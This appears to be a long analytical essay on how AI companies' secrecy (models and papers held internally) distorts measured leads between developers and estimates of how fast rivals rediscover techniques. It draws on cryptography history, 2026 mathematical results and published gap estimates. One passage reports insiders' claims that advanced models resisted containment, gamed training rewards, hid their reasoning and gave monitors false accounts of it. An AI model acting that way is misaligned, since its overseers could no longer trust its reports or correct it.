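| Mythos Preview's hacking ability | 24 February 2026 | Not released with Fable 5 | More than 105 days |
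| OpenAI's research prototype | By 14 July 2026 | None; OpenAI deactivated it | No end date |
| Model 2 | By 15 July 2026 | None planned as of 14 August 2026 | At least 30 days |
| Astra | By 1 August 2026 | From 3 September 2026 | At least 33 days |

The figures of 33 days for Astra and 105 days for Mythos Preview are both minimums, so the difference between them doesn't show that Anthropic held its model 72 days longer. If OpenAI's staff had a version of Astra in May, OpenAI may have held its model longer than Anthropic did.

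### Reasons for waiting, and who feels them more

A company's reasons for holding back a model distort its measured lead only if they affect leaders and followers differently. Safety testing takes time at every company, but the first developer to reach a new level of danger must also invent protections that a follower can partly copy. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse forbidden hacking help, and it refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get such help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had to do this training even though Anthropic had announced a model with exceptional hacking skills four months earlier, so being second may not save much time.

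Fear of misuse should give a leader more reason than a follower to hold back a model. If a rival already sells a model that can break into well-defended computers, keeping another one private protects few people. thezvi notes that Anthropic's August report considers both the total risk from its models and the risk they add to a world with other developers. By the second measure, a follower's model adds less danger than the leader's did.

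Companies also worry that releasing a model will help competitors. A rival can train its own model on a better model's answers, a practice called distillation, or use the better model to speed up its research. Anthropic tried to prevent both without withholding Fable 5 by adding programs that detect attempts at distillation and requests for help with building frontier language models, such as designing the systems that train them. Where such safeguards work, a leader can release sooner than it otherwise would. They may not have been enough for Model 2, since thezvi lists concern about accelerating others as one plausible reason for keeping it private.

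The computing power needed to run a model can delay its release at any company that is short of chips, whether it is ahead or behind. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models during research adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run them, and it planned similar monitoring for Astra's customers. A follower with few chips may wait longer than a rich leader for a model to become cheap enough to sell, which would make the leader's advantage look bigger than it was.

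A developer has more reason to delay releasing a model that is worth more to the developer than to customers. Model 2 may be such a case. thezvi suggests that Anthropic could have specialised it for internal work and left out skills that the public would want, so it might have sold poorly anyway. The leading developer has more to gain from private use because its rivals cannot buy an equally good assistant elsewhere, but this does not necessarily make its lead grow.

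Governments have recently become another cause of delay, as with the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*, by Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati, reported that officials asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages because of security concerns. Requests like this are most likely to affect whichever American company first has a striking new capability. Unless Chinese authorities impose similar delays, they would also keep American models internal for longer than Chinese ones, so release dates would understate the American lead.

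Most of these pressures fall more heavily on leaders, so release gaps from 2026 are somewhat more likely to understate internal leads than to overstate them. But company policy could easily outweigh this pattern. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. An analyst quoted by Axios described Anthropic as essentially in the lead at the time. If so, the leader kept training while a follower paused, and the internal gap may have widened. Anthropic was also keeping Model 2 internal, so release dates would not have shown all of the change.

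### Delayed papers

Companies can hold back research papers as well as models. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying some of its papers. Such delays need not affect when outsiders can use a model, because a company can sell a product that uses a technique before publishing the paper that explains it. But if analysts take a discovery date from a delayed paper, that date will be later than the actual discovery. Gopher's paper, for example, was published a year after the model was trained.

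An unpublished finding can also be negative. Buck and Anders believe that OpenAI's staff learned well before others that scaling up reinforcement learning on tasks that take many steps would not be enough for massive gains. Knowing this could save a company months of work, but a timeline built from product releases would leave out the discovery.

Still, Buck and Anders doubt that leading companies have many important algorithmic secrets. They note that open-weight models are not far behind closed ones, even though their developers have less computing power and worse data. But they add that these developers probably relied heavily on distillation, so their methods may be further behind than their models' scores suggest. If so, leading companies could have a larger hidden lead in techniques than in capabilities.

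It is hard to say whether companies now wait longer to publish papers than they used to. Few papers give the date of the result they describe, and outsiders do not see the ones companies decide not to publish.

### Weeks or a widening lag

The strongest claims that the lag is growing came in November 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies, who said that both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Some people wanted to keep future frontier models internal permanently, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

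The sources were worried about more than misuse by customers. They told Mills that advanced models had become hard to contain in internal tests and were getting better at cheating to earn rewards in training, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave the people monitoring them a false account of it. If testing can't establish that a model is safe, more weeks of testing won't make it ready for release, and there is no obvious limit to how long it stays internal. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and said the company had delayed pre-training of a recent model to improve security. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

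The debate is probably real, given the number of sources. Their description of the models is less useful for measuring leads, because it has no test scores or dates, and staff who are alarmed about safety may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is public evidence that at least one of the models is exceptional. The proof shows what Anthropic had by November, but not when it first had it.

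Buck and Anders wrote that companies release models quickly, but they did not mention Model 2 or Astra, and they expected the pattern to reverse if one company pulled clearly ahead. Later cases only partly fit that prediction. OpenAI and Anthropic were both holding back strong models in the summer of 2026, and OpenAI gave safety as its main reason. Before Astra's release, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said that companies may increasingly have to pace releases according to progress in safety, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). That pressure could keep models internal for longer even in a close race, provided that rivals face it too.

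Holding times for released models can shrink while the lag between the best internal model and the best public one grows. Suppose a company releases each of its ordinary models a month after finishing it but keeps a better research model internal for a year. The average holding time for its released models is one month, but its staff are using a model that the public won't get for most of a year. Observers who put the lag at weeks are mostly describing models that companies intend to sell, while Mills' sources are describing the best models inside the companies.

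Models intended for sale probably now stay internal for less time than GPT-4 did, roughly one to five months instead of seven. Astra is probably near the low end of that range, and Mythos Preview's general ability is in the middle. The range is a judgement, because the documented figures for both are minimums. It is unclear whether holding times have started to rise again within 2026. Astra reached the public sooner after its first documented internal use than Mythos Preview's abilities did, even though OpenAI had deliberately slowed down.

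The available examples suggest that the lag is widening for the most capable models, but they are weaker evidence than their number implies because companies now disclose more. Outsiders learned of Model 2 from a risk report and of OpenAI's prototype from a security incident. Similar models may have existed in 2024 without outsiders knowing. To distinguish a real increase from better disclosure, outsiders would need scores for each company's best internal and best released models on the same dates over several years. Anthropic's scores for Model 2 and Mythos 5 provide one such comparison, but OpenAI has published no equivalent figure for its prototype.

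## How secrecy distorts estimates of rediscovery speed

Holding times also distort estimates of how fast rivals would find a technique by themselves. Counting from the leader's release measures rivals' reaction time instead of the rediscovery interval, because by then every rival knows the technique works. For example, DeepSeek's 69-day response to o1-preview is weak evidence of how long the company would have needed if OpenAI had kept quiet.

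People need the two numbers for different decisions. A government that wants to keep a discovery secret needs to know how long it would take someone else to make the same discovery independently. A company about to release a product needs to know how long its advantage will last once rivals have seen the product.

The reaction time is usually shorter because a rival that knows a technique works can stop dividing its effort among other ideas that may all fail. Its researchers can also more easily persuade their managers to give them staff and chips.

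### A model with two rates

A simple model with invented numbers shows how large the confusion can be. Suppose a rival searching unaided finds a technique at a rate of 1 in 18 per month, for an average wait of 18 months. Once a release shows that the technique works, the rate rises to 1 in 4 per month and the average wait falls to four months. The leader holds the technique for ten months before releasing it.

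The chance that the rival is still searching after t months without help is e^(−t/18). At the release, 10 months in, that chance is e^(−10/18), or 0.57, so the rival has about a 43% chance of finding the technique before then.

Without any release, the rival would take 18 months on average from the leader's discovery. The release saves an average of 14 months for a rival that is still searching, and there is a 57% chance that it is. The mean time from the leader's discovery to the rival's is therefore

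18 − 14 × 0.57 = 10 months

An outsider who counts from the release date sees that rivals who find the technique afterward take about four months. That correctly measures how fast they react to the release, but it is less than a quarter of the 18 months that unaided discovery takes, and it stays the same however long the leader keeps the technique secret.

| Leader's holding time | Chance that the rival finds it before the release | Mean time from the leader's discovery | Mean time from the release, among later finders |
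|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4 months | 4 months |
| 3 months | 15% | 6.1 months | 4 months |
| 10 months | 43% | 10 months | 4 months |
| 24 months | 74% | 14.3 months | 4 months |

Internal dates alone don't correct the estimate. An analyst who knew every discovery date and averaged the internal gaps would get ten months, but that average mixes unaided discoveries with reactions to the release. Averaging only the unaided discoveries gives a worse estimate, 4.5 months, because it counts only rivals that succeed before the release and leaves out any that need more than ten months.

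The right calculation includes the time that unsuccessful rivals spent searching. Out of 100 such rivals, 43 would find the technique before the release, after about 4.5 months each, and 57 would search for ten months and find nothing. Together they would spend about 765 months on unaided search and make 43 discoveries, or roughly 18 months per discovery. To do this calculation for a real technique, an analyst would need to know which companies were looking for it and when they started, and companies publish that even less often than discovery dates.

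The number of rivals matters too. If five companies search separately, each with a success rate of 1 in 18 per month, the first succeeds after 3.6 months on average, and there is a 94% chance at least one has the technique within ten months. A leader can therefore lose its monopoly quickly even if each rival is slow. The 94% is probably too high for real companies, because they read the same papers and hire one another's staff, so they tend to succeed or fail together.

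The model's biggest simplification is that the rate is constant. Real rates change as new papers appear and chips get cheaper, and rumours can raise them before any release. The model also assumes the rival is already searching on the day of the leader's discovery.

### Silent finders and rivals who never succeed

A company that had a technique before the leader released it has little reason to say so afterward. Few people would believe it, and those who did would ask why it had waited. Outsiders' conclusions therefore depend on what the company does next.

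A rival that had already found the technique before the leader released it looks like a fast follower if it releases its own version soon afterward. Suppose the 43% of rivals in this position release a month after the leader, and the others release as soon as they find the technique. The average time from the leader's release to a rival's then falls from four months to 2.7, and outsiders mistake independent discovery for quick copying.

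If the silent finders never release or publish anything, unaided discovery looks rarer than it is. Suppose only ten of the 43 disclose their discoveries. An analyst who assumes that the other 90 rivals searched for ten months without success would count ten discoveries in 945 months of search, or one every 95 months, when the true figure is one every 18 months. In both cases, silence makes a release look more helpful to rivals than it was, because reactions look faster or unaided discovery looks slower.

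Lists of companies that matched a leader cause a different error by leaving out those that tried and didn't. In the example, someone who checks six months after the release and averages the times of rivals that have succeeded since the release gets 2.3 months instead of four, because the slowest 22% are still working. Unreleased models cause the same censoring problem for average holding times. If some rivals lack the chips or data to succeed at all, an average over the successful ones doesn't describe a typical rival.

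The secrets that outsiders know about are also an unrepresentative sample. An organisation has most reason to reveal an old discovery after someone else has published it, when there is nothing left to protect. Discoveries that nobody else has made tend to stay secret, so the known cases probably make rediscovery look more common than it is.

### Two secrets in cryptography

Some of the clearest internal dates come from cryptography. Public-key cryptography lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Researchers at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, invented it, and the agency kept their work secret until 1997. James Ellis showed in 1970 that such a system was possible in principle. Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and in 1974 Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line.

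Academics in the United States arrived at the same ideas a few years later. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and a way to agree on a key in 1976. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method.

| Step | At GCHQ | In public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea that it is possible | 1970 | 1976 | About 6 years |
| A practical encryption method | 1973 | 1977 | 3 to 4 years |
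| Agreeing on a key over an open line | 1974 | 1976 | 2 to 3 years |

No good evidence has emerged that Diffie and Hellman knew of GCHQ's earlier work, so theirs is about as close to unaided rediscovery as history offers. Counting from GCHQ's disclosure, which came after they published, would give a reaction time of about minus 21 years.

RSA is a less clear-cut case of rediscovery because Rivest, Shamir and Adleman had read Diffie and Hellman's paper, which set out what a public-key system should do but gave no complete example. They found one in about a year or less. The three to four years between Cocks's method and RSA therefore include a quick response to a publication, although GCHQ had published nothing.

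These gaps also don't measure how long anyone searched. Few people outside governments worked on cryptography in 1970, so much of the six years may have passed before anyone outside was looking. Inside GCHQ, too, Ellis's idea went more than three years without a practical method, until Cocks, a new recruit, found one very soon after a colleague described the problem. AI companies employ large teams working on similar problems at the same time, so their rediscovery intervals should be shorter than these, though we can't tell from the cryptography dates by how much.

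Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for much longer. It attacks a cipher by feeding it pairs of inputs and studying how the differences between them affect the outputs. Don Coppersmith, who worked on IBM's Data Encryption Standard (DES), disclosed in 1994 that the team had known of the attack by 1974 and had designed the cipher to resist it. IBM had kept the technique quiet after discussions with the US National Security Agency (NSA). Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it in about 1990, some 16 years after IBM knew of it.

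Coppersmith's account appeared two decades after the events it describes, but the cipher's design supports it. DES withstands differential cryptanalysis much better than most ciphers of its time, which would be an odd coincidence if its designers had not known about the attack.

How much a release shortens a rival's search depends on what the product reveals about the technique. Anyone could study DES, which used IBM's secret, from the mid-1970s, yet the secret survived for about 15 years. The design did not reveal that a powerful attack existed, let alone how it worked, so in the two-rate model the release of DES barely raised the rate of discovery. o1 revealed more, because users could see that longer reasoning gave better answers.

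The 16 years between IBM's discovery of the attack and its first publication overstate how long it took anyone else to find it. The NSA already understood the attack, perhaps before IBM did, and other governments may have known as well. A long gap in the open literature is therefore compatible with several quick discoveries in secret.

### Scaling laws known at three companies

The same thing seems to have happened in AI with the Chinchilla scaling laws, which DeepMind published in March 2022. If Buck and Anders are right that people at Anthropic and OpenAI already knew them, three companies had the finding before the public did. An analyst who had only the published papers would count one discovery, and would assume that later changes in how the other two companies trained their models were reactions to DeepMind's paper.

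DeepMind also had its result for some time before the paper appeared, so it may still have been first. Without dates, we can't use the claim to work out how long rediscovery took.

It also doesn't show that three groups made the discovery independently. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and could have brought the finding, or the beginnings of it, with them, in which case two companies knew of a single discovery. Rumours can also help a search, and probably few searches at AI companies are completely unaided. According to Buck and Anders, some companies track gossip about their competitors well. A researcher at a rival might have learned that someone had found a better way to spend a training budget, without learning what it was.

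Buck and Anders think that, as far as they know, little was ever widely known across the leading companies without being public, which would make Chinchilla unusual. But if a finding was widely known inside the companies and never became public, Buck, Anders and other outsiders could not count it.

### Three mathematical results of 2026

Mathematical results found by AI can be dated more precisely. A company can record the day its model produced a proof, and a computer can often check that the proof is complete. These discoveries are proofs or algorithms, not training methods, so they show how soon a rival can reach the same finding when both sides already have capable models.

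| Result | First team to have it | Second team | What the second team knew beforehand | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance problem | OpenAI, by 20 May | Anthropic, within days of 20 May | OpenAI's announcement | 20 May, then days later |
| Singularities in fluid equations (related problems) | Buckmaster and Alpöge, 15 August | OpenAI, 5 September | A rumour | 7 to 8 September |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Anthropic, 16 October | OpenAI, reportedly the same day | No public announcement | 26 October, both |

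#### The unit distance problem

The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. The mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement could do much better than a grid. OpenAI announced on 20 May that one of its models had found better arrangements, according to Campfyre's *AI Disproves 80-Year-Old Erdős Conjecture*.

Days later, Anthropic employees reported that Claude Mythos could solve the problem too. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, they gave the problem to isolated copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running on Mythos. One copy then summarised the approaches and passed them to further copies, which worked separately. Mythos often took a different route from OpenAI's model, though it reportedly found OpenAI's solution as well. The mathematician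 Daniel Litt called Anthropic's result "a bit worse".

The reaction time was a matter of days. The unaided interval is harder to define, because Anthropic's staff had been using a version of Mythos since 24 February, 85 days before OpenAI's announcement. The model may have been able to solve the problem throughout those 85 days without anyone asking it to. Anthropic engineer Sholto Douglas called the result a sign of "serious overhang", meaning that existing models could make many discoveries that nobody has yet tried to get from them. If so, OpenAI's announcement mainly gave Anthropic a reason to try this problem.

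Researchers can repeat an AI model's search without the news that prompted it, which they can't do with people. Anthropic's staff knew about OpenAI's result, but the isolated copies of Mythos may not have. If they didn't, the test comes close to measuring unaided discovery. The different routes to a solution are some evidence that Mythos wasn't copying. Much depends on whether the prompts asked for a disproof, since mathematicians had believed Erdős for nearly 80 years and a hint that he was wrong would remove half the search. The Decoder doesn't report what the prompts contained or how many attempts failed.

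Anthropic also chose a problem that an AI model had just solved, and would have had little reason to publicise a failure. Its success is therefore weak evidence of how often a model like Mythos would solve an open problem picked in advance. Both models could also have learned some of the ideas from published papers. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, a mathematician named Wood points out that OpenAI's model used, without credit, ideas very similar to some already in the literature.

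#### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize, is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, a point where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Euler equations are the same but without viscosity, the friction inside the fluid. Mathematicians study both sets of equations with and without an outside force acting on the fluid.

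Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic but took part privately, had spent almost a year on such questions using Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Willison (2026) recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that their breakthrough came on 15 August, when they showed that the Euler equations with a smooth outside force can develop a singularity.

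OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the other side's dates. The company had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September, its researchers heard a rumour that two Millennium Prize Problems had been solved, and they set the model to work on all the open problems and a few easier questions. Nearly 100 agents settled the Euler question for the case with no outside force in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, the agents proved that a singularity can form with a smooth outside force.

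Scientific American reported that Buckmaster released a statement late on Monday, 7 September. eNCA (2026) reported that OpenAI announced its proof hours after the pair released their work. The internal dates show that one team was three weeks ahead and that the other began after hearing a rumour about it. Someone with only the public dates would see two teams finishing within a day of each other and might reasonably conclude that they made the discovery independently.

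The two teams proved different Euler results, OpenAI's without an outside force and the pair's with one, so those three weeks are not strictly an internal gap. OpenAI was first on the prize problem itself, and the pair had not announced a solution.

The firmest conclusion is that a rumour can start a rival's search. The rumour OpenAI heard described no method and was wrong about what the pair had solved, yet the company had a proof four days later. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had heard of a major problem solved by Anthropic's models and was "curious if ours could do it too", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. Analysts who count only from public announcements would miss this four-day reaction time because it starts from a private event.

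People disagree about whether more than a rumour reached OpenAI. Buckmaster questioned whether the company had pursued a direction learned from the pair's unpublished work, and whether the drafts they had put into Codex played a part. The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs* reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told reporters that neither staff nor AI systems had searched user data to solve the problem. OpenAI says the proofs differ significantly, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. It also says it gave separate groups of agents the versions of the problem that call for a proof and those that call for a disproof. If this is accurate, the agents were not simply told which way the answer would go. Outsiders can't check most of this, and any leak of the approach would make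 the four days even less informative about unaided discovery.

The rumour also led OpenAI to spend far more than usual. About 10,000 agents were working at once by the end, and the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck put the computing cost at roughly 1,000 times that of the company's earlier mathematical results, according to eNCA. Willison calculates that the text the agents produced across all the problems would have cost $15 million at the public prices for GPT-6 Astra. The faster rate in the two-rate model thus combines two effects, because a rival that hears of a success has a better idea of where to look and may also look much harder. A poorer company would get only the better idea of where to look, so OpenAI's four days are a bad guide to how fast it would react.

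OpenAI might have found the proof soon even without the rumour. It says the new model's sudden improvement was another reason for the effort, and the model had been in training for only four days when the rumour arrived. A company with such a model would probably have tried it on famous problems within weeks or months. We can't tell from the dates whether the rumour brought the proof forward by a month or a year.

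Willison compares the episode to computer security, where a rumour of an unpatched flaw is now enough for someone to set AI agents looking for it. The comparison fits mathematics better than AI training. GPT-6 Astra wrote and checked a formal version of OpenAI's proof in 17 hours, whereas a company that hears of a new training technique may need weeks of large experiments to test its own version. Rumours should therefore shorten the search for training techniques less than the search for proofs, although Reuters' story about Strawberry may have let OpenAI's rivals start two months earlier.

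#### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The 3-SAT problem asks whether a list of simple logical conditions can all be true at once. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, held that the time any algorithm needs to solve it grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, dated 26 October, announced that the hypothesis is false. Anthropic released its own refutation later the same day, California time, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

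Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input, and that staff then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. It describes OpenAI's result as independent and concurrent. Without the 16 October date, Anthropic would appear to have reacted within hours.

OpenAI's model found its algorithm on the same day, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). The article gives no source for that date. It does cite a report in *Science* that OpenAI's first version was unreadable and that a team spent ten days rewriting it, which fits a discovery on or shortly before 16 October. Taking both dates as correct, each company held its result for ten days, and the internal gap in days is

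0 + 10 − 10 = 0

This is the best-documented unaided rediscovery of the three, because both companies had the algorithm before either announced anything. The evidence is still limited, because both companies benefit from being seen as early and no public record made at the time supports either date.

A single gap of zero isn't enough to estimate a rate of discovery, which would require knowing when each company first tried the problem and how many attempts failed. But the coincidence is evidence against a constant rate. If a rival had a 1 in 18 chance of finding such a result each month, its chance of finding one within a day of the leader would be about 1 in 540. The odds are less remarkable than they look, because people notice coincidences and forget the many results that only one company found. Even so, something probably raised both companies' chances at about the same time.

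The two companies most likely refuted the hypothesis so close together because their models had made similar progress. Researchers had failed to refute it for the previous 27 years. After Navier–Stokes, both companies also had an obvious reason to try their best models on famous problems. A rumour could have prompted one of them, as it had in September, but there is no public evidence of one this time. The average human search time is useless for predicting how soon a second company will find a result like this, which depends much more on when that company gets a good enough model.

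Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had both posted simpler proofs by 28 October, two days after the method became public, according to Computational Complexity. They had the original proofs to learn from, so those two days measure how fast experts can digest a published method, which takes less time than rediscovering it or reacting to a bare announcement.

The low cost of the search suggests the secret would not have lasted long among companies with similar models. OpenAI's agents used about 130 billion output tokens on Navier–Stokes. Claude used 14 million, which would cost about $700 at the prices Willison used for OpenAI's effort. The token count may leave out failed attempts, and Anthropic's internal model has no public price. But if the search was anywhere near that cheap, a company with a comparable model could have found the algorithm soon after deciding to look, while researchers without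 one might have needed many more years. In that case, Anthropic and OpenAI would have protected the discovery for longer by keeping their models internal than by keeping the algorithm secret.

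## What the correction does to published gaps and to predictions of a decisive lead

Published estimates of how far one group of AI developers trails another range from about four months to ten. Analysts measure these gaps between public releases, so the estimates need correcting for the time between internal discovery and release. Analysts also disagree about what counts as catching up, and that choice matters about as much as the correction.

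### The main estimates

Epoch AI found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026, but that figure depends on a lenient test. Scores on its capabilities index are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from resampled benchmark results. It treated an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model's best estimate had to be higher, the average gap would be six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, which is about seven months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year.

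Epoch AI measured the gap between China and the United States by taking the best Chinese model on each day and calculating how long it had been since the leading American model was no better. It counted scores within one point of each other as equal. The gap averaged seven months, and its maximum was 14 months, from GPT-4's release in March 2023 until a Chinese model first passed it in May 2024.

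Even the choice between two public dates can change such a figure by months. Epoch AI wrote in the same comparison, whose newest models date from December 2025, that no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3. In Epoch AI's later scores, Kimi K2.5 is slightly ahead of o3. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026, just over nine months after OpenAI released o3 but 13 months after OpenAI announced it. The nine-month figure is safer, because the model OpenAI announced may not have been identical to the one it released.

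A study of 17 benchmarks, using about 110 comparisons, found larger gaps between open and closed models. It set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between the releases of the first closed model and the first open model to score above each one. Open models were four to six months behind on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones, whose questions are harder to train on. The private figure may be a little high, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes serve them badly. The study measures one of its gaps from the release of o1-preview to that of DeepSeek R1, which leaves out the eight months or more that OpenAI had the technique behind o1-preview before releasing it.

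Hacking skills show a similar gap. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that lists its research, the best open model in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the older GLM-5.2, from June 2026. It did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on narrow tasks and Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on longer attacks against simulated networks. AISI therefore puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier open models.

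These figures measure how long ago the leader had a model as capable as the follower's latest, so they don't show how far the leader has advanced since. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen. GLM-5.2 matched models from before April, so its gap would still have been four to seven months if the April jumps had been twice as large.

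In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that the gap between open and closed models widens and narrows in cycles. A closed developer jumps ahead with an advance, then others work out what it did and catch up. They divide the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools), and use different benchmarks for each. In the reasoning era, an updated DeepSeek R1 closed the gap to o1 after 8.5 months. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. They conclude that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era.

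Cloutier and colleagues consider the objection that longer safety testing at American companies makes the latest figure too short. They reply that such delays are not new. By their count, OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days, while Anthropic held Mythos for only 114 days before releasing Fable 5, assuming that training ended in mid-February. This suggests that leaders' delays have shrunk, but the paper doesn't measure closing times from either model. It measures the closing time for reasoning from the release of o1-preview, and OpenAI probably had a comparable system two to eight months earlier. Counting from that system gives 10.5 to 16.5 months, less however long DeepSeek held its updated R1. The closing time for agents is measured from the release of Opus 4.5, and the only documented figure for how long Anthropic held that model is a minimum of 11 days. Followers have probably become faster,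 but the evidence is too imprecise to show that the closing time halves in each era.

A model can also catch up on benchmarks before it catches up in practical use. Cloutier and colleagues report that Kimi K3 beats Fable 5 on their combined score, but their staff still prefer Fable 5 for daily work.

| Estimate | Comparison | Gap | Dates used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | Open behind closed, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test | Release |
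| Epoch AI, countries | China behind the United States, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14 | Release |
| Study of 17 benchmarks | Open behind closed, 2026 | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones | Release |
| Epoch AI, hacking | Open behind closed, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Presumably release |
| AISI, hacking | Open behind closed, June 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Month of release |
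| Cloutier and colleagues | Open behind closed, agent era | 4.8 to 6 months | Release |

### Correcting a seven-month gap

Suppose a follower releases a matching model seven months after the leader. The table shows the internal gap that the identity gives for four pairs of holding times. All figures are in months.

| Leader's holding time | Follower's holding time | Internal gap | Where it would fit |
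|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 + 1 − 1 = 7 | Both companies release promptly |
| 3 | 1 | 7 + 3 − 1 = 9 | The leader spends longer on safeguards for a powerful model |
| 7 | 1 | 7 + 7 − 1 = 13 | The leader waits as long as OpenAI did with GPT-4 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 + 1 − 4 = 4 | The follower has a model but can't yet afford to serve it |

For models released in 2026, an internal gap of seven to nine months seems most likely. Leading companies appear to have kept commercial models internal for roughly one to five months, so three is a reasonable middle figure, and five would raise the internal gap to 11 months. There is little direct evidence of how long Chinese and open-weight developers wait before releasing a model, so one month is a guess, based on their need to attract users before a better model makes theirs obsolete. A follower could wait four months, particularly if it is short of chips, but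 the best-documented slow follower, DeepMind with Gopher, had no product to sell.

The 13-month figure is too high for 2026 but relevant to the earlier part of Epoch AI's China comparison. Chinese developers were trying to match GPT-4 until May 2024. If GPT-4's release date set the start of the gap on a third of the days in the comparison, then dating the model from August 2022 would add more than two months to the seven-month average. The 14-month maximum could have been up to 21 months when measured from internal dates. Any time that Chinese developers held their own models before release would reduce both adjusted figures.

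If closed models are held for three months before release and open models for one, Epoch AI's four-month gap between them becomes six months. Epoch AI's own stricter test has the same effect without any change of dates, and moving from public to private benchmarks adds about four months. Correcting a published gap for secrecy while ignoring these choices therefore leaves the larger error in place.

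### Why scores are a poor guide to technique

Distillation, or training on a leader's answers, lets a follower match the leader's scores without learning its methods, so a follower four months behind in capability can be much further behind in technique. A follower that relies on distillation can't start until it has access to the leader's model, so holding the model longer also delays the follower. Suppose the leader holds its model for three months, and the follower needs six months after the release to train a match and one more to release it. The release gap is seven months and the internal gap is nine. If the leader holds the model for six more months, the release gap is still seven months, but the internal gap grows to 15. The release gap in such cases measures only how long the follower takes to train and release a match.

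Scores can also make a gap in technique look too long. A developer with few chips may know every important method and still train weaker models because it can't use the methods at the same scale. Analysts could tell a shortage of chips from a gap in technique if trailing developers published what they had tried and when it first worked. DeepSeek's paper on R1 described the model's training in detail, but few developers publish that much, and even a full description of a method doesn't show when it first worked.

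A follower's dependence on a leader's outputs also matters for forecasts. A follower that keeps pace by distillation could fall behind quickly if the leader stopped releasing its best models, even if the follower's scores had stayed close for years.

### What the predictions said about the size of a lead

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known account of how one project might gain a permanent lead. He called the result a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a technological or other advantage large enough to dominate the world. The lead this requires depends on the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If takeoff lasts days, the first project will almost certainly finish before another begins, but if it lasts decades, several projects can go through it together without any of them ever being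 far ahead.

A takeoff lasting months or years may or may not give one project a decisive lead. In one of Bostrom's examples, a project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to the "crossover", after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself. Reaching superintelligence takes another three months. The leader gets there three months before its rival reaches the crossover. The rival therefore reaches the crossover in month 15, so it must have started six months after the leader. A six-month lead is enough in a one-year takeoff, provided that the rival can't speed up by copying.

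Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, and Robin Hanson, an economist, debated whether one AI could gain a decisive lead on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. Yudkowsky expected that a single AI would probably improve itself over weeks or hours until it was far more capable than anything else. At that speed, a lead of a few weeks or less could decide the outcome. Hanson agreed that machine intelligence could make the economy grow enormously faster, but he expected developers to trade with and borrow from one another, so most would advance together.

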